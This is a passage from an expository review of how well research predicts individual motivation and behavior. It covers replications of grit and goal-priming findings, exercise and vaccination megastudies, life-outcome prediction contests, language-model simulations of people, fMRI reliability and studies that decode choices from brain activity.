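Neither trial exactly repeated the American one, because the students were younger or older and the programs differed. Yeager and colleagues had also warned that not every growth mindset program would raise grades. But a forecaster who relied on the theory would have expected at least some improvement in England, where the program changed pupils' beliefs more than the American program had.

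### Grit, goal priming, rewards and goal setting

Grit is the psychologist Angela Duckworth's name for passion and perseverance for long-term goals. A 2017 meta-analysis by Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, covering almost 67,000 people, found a correlation of only 0.18 between grit and academic performance, which means grit explained about 3% of the variance in performance. Grit also correlated at 0.84 with conscientiousness, so it may be largely conscientiousness under a new name.

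The most famous finding about grit held up. In 2007, Duckworth reported that grit predicted which new cadets at West Point, the US military academy, would complete a grueling summer of training. In 2019, she and her colleagues found the same among more than 11,000 cadets. But about 95% of all cadets complete the training, compared with roughly 98% of those who score one standard deviation above average on grit, so the best forecast for nearly any cadet, whatever their grit score, is that they will finish.

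Goal priming is the claim that subtle cues can trigger a goal without people noticing. In an experiment John Bargh and his colleagues published in 2001, students who saw words such as "win" and "achieve" in one puzzle did better at later puzzles. In 2013, Christine Harris and her colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues nevertheless found an average effect of 0.35 across 133 studies of priming with words. This average deserves some suspicion, because the average effect for ego depletion was nearly twice as large before the multi-laboratory tests found an effect close to zero.

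The evidence that rewards can weaken people's interest in an activity is more consistent, at least for certain kinds of reward. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no promise. Children who received the certificate as a surprise drew as much as before. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner, whose self-determination theory predicts this effect, combined 128 experiments in 1999. They found that people who expected a reward for doing or completing a task later spent less of their free time on it, by 0.36 to 0.40 standard deviations, while praise increased that time by 0.33. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had argued in 1994 that rewards reduce interest only under narrow conditions. Both sides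 agree that the effect depends on the kind of reward, so a forecaster who knew only that someone would receive a reward could not say whether their interest would rise or fall. The 1999 averages also come from published experiments, so they could be too large for the same reasons as the early estimates for ego depletion.

Goal setting has a better record. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argued from decades of experiments that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. A 2017 meta-analysis by Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage covered 141 papers with 16,523 people and found that setting goals changed behavior by 0.34 standard deviations, and by more when the goals were difficult or public. The effect has appeared for many kinds of behavior and has not had a run of failed retests like ego depletion's. The evidence still comes from pooled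 studies, so the effect's size is less certain than its direction.

### Megastudies and expert forecasts

These effects are hard to compare because they come from studies with different people, tasks and measures. A megastudy avoids this problem. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines it as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, using the same objectively measured outcome.

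The first large megastudy on exercise appeared in December 2021. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week programs on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities worked in small teams to design the programs. Most followed a common template, which Inverse describes in *Habit Forming*. Members planned their workouts on a calendar, received text reminders, and earned points worth about 22 cents for each visit. The teams added their own ideas, such as a free audiobook or advice on thinking of exercise as fun. Members checked in with a card, so the researchers did not have to rely on what people said about their exercise.

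During the four weeks, 45% of the programs produced statistically significant increases in weekly visits, ranging from 9% to 27%. The basic combination of planning, reminders and small rewards increased visits by 9%, according to CBS News. Penn Today reports that the most successful program added a bonus of 125 points, worth 9 cents, for members who came to their next planned workout after missing one. Two of the five best programs paid this kind of bonus, and another paid more per visit, according to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*. The 27% is probably somewhat too high, because the best result among 54 programs is likely to be partly due to chance.

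In the ten weeks after the four-week programs ended, only 8% of them, or about four, still had a measurable effect. Even if none had a lasting effect, one or two would have seemed to by chance. When the researchers pooled the programs that had worked during the four weeks, they found that some of the effect carried over, in about the same proportion as in earlier research.

Milkman and colleagues also asked impartial judges to forecast the results, and the judges failed to predict which programs would work best. Some programs that their designers had fully expected to increase exercise did not, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *A penny for your squats*.

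People do better at forecasting whether a published finding will replicate. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, as the Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Three automated methods were not consistently effective. Replications may be easier to judge because published studies differ in obvious ways, such as sample size and the plausibility of the claim. The gym programs all came from experts who thought they would work, and most shared the same basic design, so the judges had to predict small differences between reasonable ideas.

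A later megastudy tested 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on 689,693 customers of Walmart pharmacies. The most effective approaches included telling people that a flu shot was "waiting" for them and sending more than one reminder, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. As in the gym study, these were simple, practical prompts that would have been hard to predict from a theory of motivation.

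### Why a finding can replicate and still predict individuals poorly

A replication tests whether an average difference between groups appears again. With enough people, researchers can reliably detect a very small difference, but the larger sample doesn't make that difference more useful for predicting an individual. Suppose we pick one person at random from the treatment group and one from the comparison group. If outcomes in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the chance that the two people differ in the predicted direction is Φ(d/√2), where d is the effect in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

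| Finding | Effect (d) | Chance that a random pair differs as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion after brief tasks, 2021 test | 0.06 | 52% |
| Growth mindset, lower-achieving American students | 0.11 | 53% |
| Ego depletion after 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59 to 60% |
| Goal setting, pooled studies | 0.34 | 59% |
| Ego depletion, 2010 estimate | 0.62 | 67% |

Even if the original estimate for ego depletion had been right, a third of such pairs would have gone the wrong way.

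In *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, Barnett and Macnamara (2023) reanalyzed a 2016 trial with about 300 ninth-grade students that tested a 25-minute exercise teaching that people can change their personalities. The original researchers had reported that the exercise raised grades by 0.28 standard deviations. Barnett and Macnamara paired every treated student with every student in the comparison group and found that the treated student had higher grades in only about half of the pairs. They suggest that the exercise either did very little or helped some students and harmed almost as many others.

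An average gain of 0.10 grade points could mean that every student gains 0.10, or that one in ten gains a full point and the others gain nothing. Researchers cannot tell which is true by comparing the two groups' averages. To measure the effect on one student, they would need to know that student's grades both with and without the exercise, and they can observe only one of the two. Comparing a treated student with one from the comparison group doesn't solve this, because the untreated student may have higher grades simply from always having been better at school. Repeating the experiment in 50 more schools would give a more precise average but would not by itself show how the gains are distributed.

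Studies that test each person under every condition avoid this problem, and sometimes show that the average pattern is uncommon. Barnett and Macnamara describe an experiment in which people rated neutral faces that the researchers had paired with positive, neutral or negative ones. On average, people rated the neutral faces highest when they were paired with positive faces and lowest when they were paired with negative ones, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. Yet only 11 of the 45 participants (24%) showed that order. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, so about 17% of people would show the predicted order by chance.

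Some findings replicate well because nearly everyone shows the effect, but that uniformity can make them poor predictors of how individuals differ. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink in which a word appears, and almost all of them are slower when the word is the name of another color. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* reproduced this effect but found no ego depletion. A forecaster can safely predict that a particular person will slow down. But people differ so little in how much they slow down that random error makes up a large part of the differences in their scores, so a person's score is a weak guide to whether they have more self-control than someone else. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner called this the reliability paradox in 2018. Experimenters prefer tasks on which everyone responds alike, but predicting individual differences requires tasks on which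 people differ consistently.

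## How well do rich data and machine learning predict individual people?

Researchers have predicted most individual outcomes only moderately well, even with thousands of facts about each person and a free choice of method. Theories of motivation might predict poorly because they are wrong, or because individual behavior is hard to predict by any means. Prediction contests help distinguish these explanations. Contestants can ignore theory and use whatever works, so if they predicted much better than the theories do, the main problem would be that the theories are wrong.

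### The Fragile Families Challenge

One large contest used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers and teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, compiled 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

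Contestants trained their models on the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organizers withheld the other half, using some of it for a public leaderboard and the rest as holdout data that nobody saw until the contest ended. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning.

The best R² on the holdout data was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by about 11%. Salganik and colleagues compared the winning models with a simple regression that used only four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. This regression did only slightly worse than the winning models and better than many of the entries.

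The choice of method made little difference. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes, and the teams tended to predict the same families badly. Grades were hardest to predict for children whose grades were unusually high or low. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced the event. A model with weak evidence makes predictions close to the average, so it misses the unusual cases that a school or social worker would most want to find.

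Some of these outcomes are poor tests of motivation research, since a layoff depends more on the employer than on the worker's motives. Grades and grit come closer to what theories of motivation try to predict, but the contestants predicted neither well. They had to predict six years ahead, from data with about six times as many variables as families. A larger dataset or a shorter forecast might have given better results.

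### Understanding without prediction

Before the contest ended in 2017, researchers had already learned a good deal from the Fragile Families data, or believed they had. By 2020 the data had produced more than 750 journal articles. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile this apparent understanding with the poor predictions:

- If the ability to predict is the measure of understanding, researchers understand children's development quite poorly.
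- Understanding may instead come from description or from knowledge of causes. Researchers can carefully describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth.
- Existing knowledge may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why these outcomes are hard to predict. Researchers who study the weather and the stock market already treat unpredictability as something to explain.

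The second answer is reasonable for much of social science, but it is less helpful to someone who claims to know why a particular student failed, because the same knowledge would have given little warning of the failure. Researchers who give the third answer need to estimate how much of the error nobody could have avoided. Otherwise, they could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the outcome was unpredictable.

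### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch contest that produced such an estimate for one outcome, having a child. Using information from 2020 and earlier, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the task used government registers covering all 5.9 million residents of that age, with records of family, work, income and housing that mostly went back to the mid-1990s. The other used a survey of 1,382 people that also covered health, values, personality, relationships and whether people intended to have children.

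In the registers, 15% of people had a child in those three years, so guessing that nobody would is right 85% of the time. The organizers therefore scored the models by F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of correct predictions among people who had a child, and precision is the share of correct predictions among people the model predicted would have one.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

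A perfect model scores 1. The ceiling in the table is Sivak and colleagues' estimate of the best possible score, given the role of chance in conception and pregnancy.

| Basis of the prediction | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child, and when | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
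| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

When the best survey model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time (its precision), but it identified only 66% of the people who had one (its recall). The best register model had a similar recall (64%) but a precision of only 55%. These figures imply that the register model's predictions were correct for about 87% of people, two percentage points better than guessing that nobody would have a child.

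The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because a high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common, and having a child was more common among the people in the survey (22%). When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the register model's 0.59. The survey model also did better when they tested both models on the same people, even though it was trained on 987 people and the register model on about four million.

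Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they intended to do. A model that used only these intentions scored 0.64, and just 38% of the contestants' survey models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed intentions from two of the strongest models, their scores dropped substantially, and none of the survey's other questions made up for the loss. Intentions may be especially informative here because having a child is occasional and carefully considered, and the earlier research on habit found that intentions predict occasional acts relatively well.

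More data and newer methods helped less than one might expect. The register model improved little with training data beyond about 100,000 people. The winning models in both versions combined many decision trees, a well-established technique. Two teams instead trained neural networks on people's life histories, one of them a language model given the histories as text, and both networks scored 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

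To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which chance was the only source of error. They took the age, partnership status and intentions of real women from the survey, and assumed that everyone with a partner who wanted a child tried continuously for three years and that nobody else did. For each simulated couple, the computer drew at random how easily they could conceive, when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. It also assigned some births at random to people who were trying to avoid pregnancy. Finally, the researchers trained a model on the simulated births, using as inputs everything that mattered except the results of the random draws.

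The ceiling for the survey was 0.94 if contraceptive failure causes 1% of births, and 0.86 if it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. Chance in reproduction could therefore account for very roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap between the best survey model's 0.76 and a perfect score. Some of what the simulation treats as chance may be predictable from genetic or medical data. But the simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a breakup, and assumes nobody changes their mind. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate.

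The result gives some support to the idea that outcomes can be hard to predict for reasons a theory can specify, but it does not show that the remaining error is unavoidable. In a shorter account of the contest, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest that the modest accuracy may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes." Better measurements might still reduce some of the error. For example, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both kinds of data.

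### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

Predictions are more accurate for the next choice in a simple task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical task, people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards and learn from the results. Centaur receives the instructions and everything the person has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

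Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. They scored each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, while the other models gave it 56 or 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment, and it also beat them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option.

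Centaur predicts individuals' choices, but this is much easier than predicting a teenager's grades because there are few options, the setting never changes, and the model is given the person's most recent choices. Binz and colleagues mainly compare Centaur with other models, which doesn't show how close its accuracy comes to people's own consistency when they repeat a task.

A harder test is to have Centaur complete a whole experiment by itself, with its earlier choices serving as the record for each new one. In one reward task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and in another it reproduced people's mix of strategies. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared Centaur with specialized models on both predicting and generating behavior, and concluded that it is not yet a dependable substitute for human participants.

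Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step toward "a unified model of behavior sans cognition." *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices is evidence of the same mechanisms. They are right that a network can predict a choice without working as a person does, but such a network could still help researchers find better theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from choices simulated by Centaur, and the researchers checked those theories against ten experiments with real people. The results suggest that theories developed this way can also apply to humans.

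### Simulations of particular people

Several groups have tried to simulate individuals by giving a language model detailed information about one person and prompting it to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and views. Participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games.

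The table shows results from the current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld the answers the simulations had to predict and removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error, personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error, economic games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
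| Most common answer, or the average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On survey questions about matters such as politics, religion and family, the richest simulations matched people's answers 72.8% of the time, while people matched their own answers from two weeks apart 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "relative accuracy" of 92%. This is flattering, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75% on the same measure. The simulations covered about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative comparison.

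Forecasts can also be more accurate than people are consistent. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, depending on mood. Two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. Predictions based on a person's interview and survey answers were no better than predicting the average choice for everybody, even though people's choices were fairly stable over two weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The simulations were also more likely than real people to choose whatever would earn the most.

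A study of "digital twins," as researchers call such simulations, found smaller gains across a wider range of questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. For most outcomes, they measured accuracy by taking the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale, and subtracting it from 1.

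The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for simulations given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, compared with 0.145 for the simulations given only demographic facts. At a correlation of 0.20, guesses about whether someone is above or below the median are right about 56% of the time.

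The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from asking only about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer language models did not solve these problems, and using Centaur as the base model made the predictions worse.

Earlier tests had seemed more encouraging. Peng and colleagues cite relative accuracies of 85% for the first version of the interview study and 88% for an earlier test of their own twins, where raw accuracy was 72%. That test did not compare the twins with simulations given only demographic facts, so it could not show how much the 500 answers had improved accuracy.

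Some of the disagreement comes from using different correlations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses two kinds. The first compares the twins' answers to a single question with the real answers across many people. The second compares one twin's answers with the real person's answers across many questions. The second can be high even if the twin captures nothing distinctive about the person, because most people agree more with some statements than with others. Peng and colleagues' 0.20 is of the first kind, which is more relevant to predicting who will buy a product or vote for a candidate.

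The type of question probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted people's attitudes largely from their other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about many new situations. Their results agree better than their headline figures do, since detailed information about a person also did not improve predictions in Park and colleagues' economic games.

### Forecasting the average result of an experiment

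Language models do much better at forecasting which treatments will have larger average effects. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. A typical experiment might show different groups different messages and then compare their opinions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the forecast.

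GPT-4's forecasts of the effects in social science experiments correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the research by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 is unlikely to have just recalled the results from its training data, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time that data ended.

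GPT-4 was forecasting effects averaged over many participants, so a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual effects does not mean that it could predict 72% of the differences among people. Comparing two groups also removes some of the model's errors. If the simulated people are too trusting by the same amount in both groups, the difference between the groups is still correct. These errors do not cancel for a digital twin, because its answer has to match one particular person's.

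The forecasts were more reliable about the order of the effects than about their size. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the study, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. In five experiments, Park and colleagues' richest simulations also ranked the effects well but typically estimated them at almost five times their real size.

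The forecasts were also weaker for questions closer to individual prediction. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that, in the earlier version of the research, GPT-4's correlations were low for differences in how demographic groups responded to a treatment and for field experiments, which take place in everyday settings. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found lower correlations in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though GPT-4 did about as well there as pooled experts. Matching experts is a modest standard, since expert judges failed to predict which programs would work best in the gym megastudy.

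## Do brain measurements predict choices better than questionnaires do?

Brain measurements usually predict an individual's choices less well than simple questions do, though they sometimes forecast the behavior of large groups better. This may seem surprising, because questionnaires work only if people know their own motives and report them honestly, and brain scans don't depend on either. Neuroscience also has some of the most exact theories of motivation, which predict average behavior well in controlled experiments.

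### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. Many dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives (R) and the reward it expected (V). This difference is called the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = R − V

The animal then revises its expectation:

new V = V + α × δ

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one surprise changes the expectation. Suppose a light comes on just before a thirsty monkey receives juice worth 10 units. The monkey expects nothing at first, its learning rate is 0.7, and the experimenters withhold the juice on the third trial.

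| Trial | Expected (V) | Received (R) | Prediction error (δ) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | +3 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 0 | −9.1 | 2.7 |

The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons behave much as the formula predicts. They fire more when a reward is better than expected, do not respond when it is fully expected, and fire less when it is worse than expected. If a reward such as juice comes late, their firing dips at the usual time and rises when the reward arrives.

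Single neurons follow the formula less clearly than their average does. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 dopamine neurons in rats. Only 13 showed a statistically significant response to unexpected rewards, and only 7 to the omission of expected ones, although the neurons as a group shifted in the predicted directions. Each test compared five early trials with five late ones, so it could easily have missed a real response.

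To forecast what one person will learn, a researcher would also need that person's learning rate. *Environmentally derived subgroups of preadolescents with family history of substance use* applied a similar formula to American children and set the rate at 0.7 for all of them. This simplification is common in brain imaging, but it removes one of the differences among people that could make the formula useful for predicting individuals.

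### Wanting and liking

Experiments on rats led the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues to distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behavior, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Berridge had previously thought, like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure, as he recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge from a rat's face how much it likes a food. Changing the rats' dopamine changed how hard they would work for food but did not reliably change these facial reactions.

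Later experiments support the distinction. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, while blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that in people, drugs that block dopamine reduced how much they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but not how much they said they enjoyed it.

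The distinction also helps explain addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produces wanting, addicted people should then crave the drug more without enjoying it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine produced pleasure instead, they should enjoy their drugs more and might need less of them, which nobody considers an accurate description of addiction.

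It is less clear how often wanting and liking diverge in everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that people normally want things because they find them rewarding, and that most examples of divergence involve drugs, brain stimulation or illness. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it fits the earlier finding that enjoyment predicts behavior modestly well. The theory predicts how raising or lowering dopamine will affect effort on average. It is less useful for predicting who will become addicted, because only some people are susceptible and the theory does not by itself identify them.

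### How reliably do brain scans tell people apart?

Most research on human motivation and the brain uses functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. In a typical study, people do a task in the scanner, such as playing for money, and researchers compare their brain activity under two conditions. If a person's brain response to winning money is to predict what they do next month, it should at least be similar when they repeat the task next week.

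Researchers measure this consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences among people. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* gives the usual guidelines: below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.59 is fair, 0.6 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments with 1,008 participants in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* and found an average ICC of 0.397. They concluded that common task-functional MRI measures are not currently suitable for studying differences among people.

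Low reliability limits how well a measure can predict an outcome. Even if researchers measure the outcome perfectly, the highest correlation the measure can have with it is roughly the square root of the measure's reliability, which is 0.63 for a reliability of 0.397. So even if a brain response were perfectly related to how much people exercise, a forecaster using a measurement of it with this reliability would correctly guess whether someone exercises more than the median person only about 72% of the time.

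The low reliability is partly due to the tasks, since many of them, like the Stroop task, produce much the same response in nearly everyone. But in *The YOUth cohort study*, behavior on a task that required people to hold back a response had a reliability of 0.85, while brain activity during the same task had a reliability of only 0.44 or 0.52, depending on the comparison. Reliability also varies widely between measures. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies, cited in *The YOUth cohort study*, found values from 0.16 to 0.88, so some measures may be good enough for a particular purpose despite the average of 0.397.

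### How many people does it take to link brains to behavior?

Even reliable brain measurements have weak links to psychological differences among people. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) examined three datasets covering about 50,000 people in total. The main analysis correlated brain measurements from 3,928 children aged 9 and 10 with 41 other measures, mostly of mental ability, mental health and family background. The brain measurements were the thickness of the brain's outer layer and how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together while a person rests.

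The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01, and only 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.06. The largest one that replicated in a separate group of children was 0.16, which would allow correct guesses about 55% of the time. Poor reliability cannot be the main reason the correlations were so weak, because the thickness measurements had a reliability above 0.96 and predicted no better than the less reliable activity measurements.

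Small studies had reported much larger correlations. Marek and colleagues explain why by drawing many random samples from their data. With 25 people, about the median for brain imaging studies, chance can move a correlation up or down by as much as 0.52. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same question, and the one with the more striking result would find it easier to publish. With fewer than 500 people, a statistically significant link had about a 5% chance of being significant again in a new sample of the same size, and that chance rose to only 25% with nearly 2,000 people.

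Combining information from the whole brain works better. The best such model in the study predicted children's scores on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.39 in new data. That is 15% of the variance, somewhat less than intentions explain in behavior. Most models did worse, with an average correlation of 0.46 in the data used to build them and 0.17 in new data. The models mainly predicted results on tests of ability and mental health, so they provide little direct evidence about motives. Personality is closer to motivation, and *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes problems in reproducing an earlier link between personality and the brain's connections, though it does not conclude that no link exists.

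Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) think the demand for thousands of participants goes too far. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, they argue that whole-brain models can give repeatable results with far fewer people, because these models capture patterns that no single region shows. This is a good reason not to dismiss every smaller study, though a repeatable link can still be weak.

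*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) recommends improving the design of studies as well as their size. Researchers can recruit people who differ more from one another, or scan the same people several times and analyze changes within each person separately from differences among people. Recruiting more varied people makes a link easier to detect, but it does not reduce the error in a forecast for a typical person. Repeated scans are more promising for individual prediction. Marek and colleagues also favor within-person studies, along with experiments that test an intervention such as a treatment, because these often find larger effects and can work with small samples.

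### Decoding a choice before the person reports making it

Some experiments try to predict a particular person's next action. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of deciding to. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, that began several hundred milliseconds before the reported decision. Many people took this as evidence that the brain makes a decision before the person is aware of it.

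Later experiments tried to predict what people would choose as well as when they would act. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues asked 12 people to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. The letter on a screen changed every half second, and people reported which letter was showing when they became aware of their decision. A computer program learned to tell left from right presses using brain activity from nine of the ten scanner sessions, then predicted the presses in the tenth. The researchers repeated this until each session had served as the test.

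Activity at the very front of the brain predicted the choice with up to 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were better than chance from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision. The activity patterns became more alike and more informative as the decision approached, and they stopped predicting the choice afterward. Bode and colleagues think the activity is an unconscious intention that gradually develops into a decision. An earlier experiment by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) had found similar results, with 55 to 60% accuracy, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*.

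People's previous choices could predict their next ones as well as brain scans do, because people are bad at behaving randomly and tend to repeat or alternate their choices. Lages and Jaworska (*How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, 2012) had 20 people do the same button-pressing task that Soon and colleagues used, and predicted each press from the one before it. Accuracy was 61.6% for the 12 people whose left and right presses were about evenly balanced, as they were for the participants Soon and colleagues had selected. Among 19 of the 20 people, it was 55.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. In a second task, people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. Their previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy, compared with 61 to 71% in an earlier brain imaging study of that task, depending on the brain region.

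Lages and Jaworska suspect that the scans may have picked up traces of the previous press, but they say their results do not refute the brain studies. Bode and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt that such traces explain their results. Their participants waited about 30 seconds between presses on average, and leftover activity should have been strongest just after a press, when the researchers found no useful signal. They also found almost no sign of regular patterns in the presses, although each session had only about 11 presses, too few for a sensitive test. The scans may therefore contain real information about the coming choice, but that information is no more useful for forecasting than knowing which button the person pressed last.

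The signals may also reflect constant random fluctuations in brain activity rather than an early decision. When people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, a fluctuation may push their brain activity over the threshold for acting. Researchers who average the activity just before many movements will then see a gradual rise, even though no decision occurs until the activity crosses the threshold. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* cautions that the evidence for this explanation of the readiness potential is so far only indirect.

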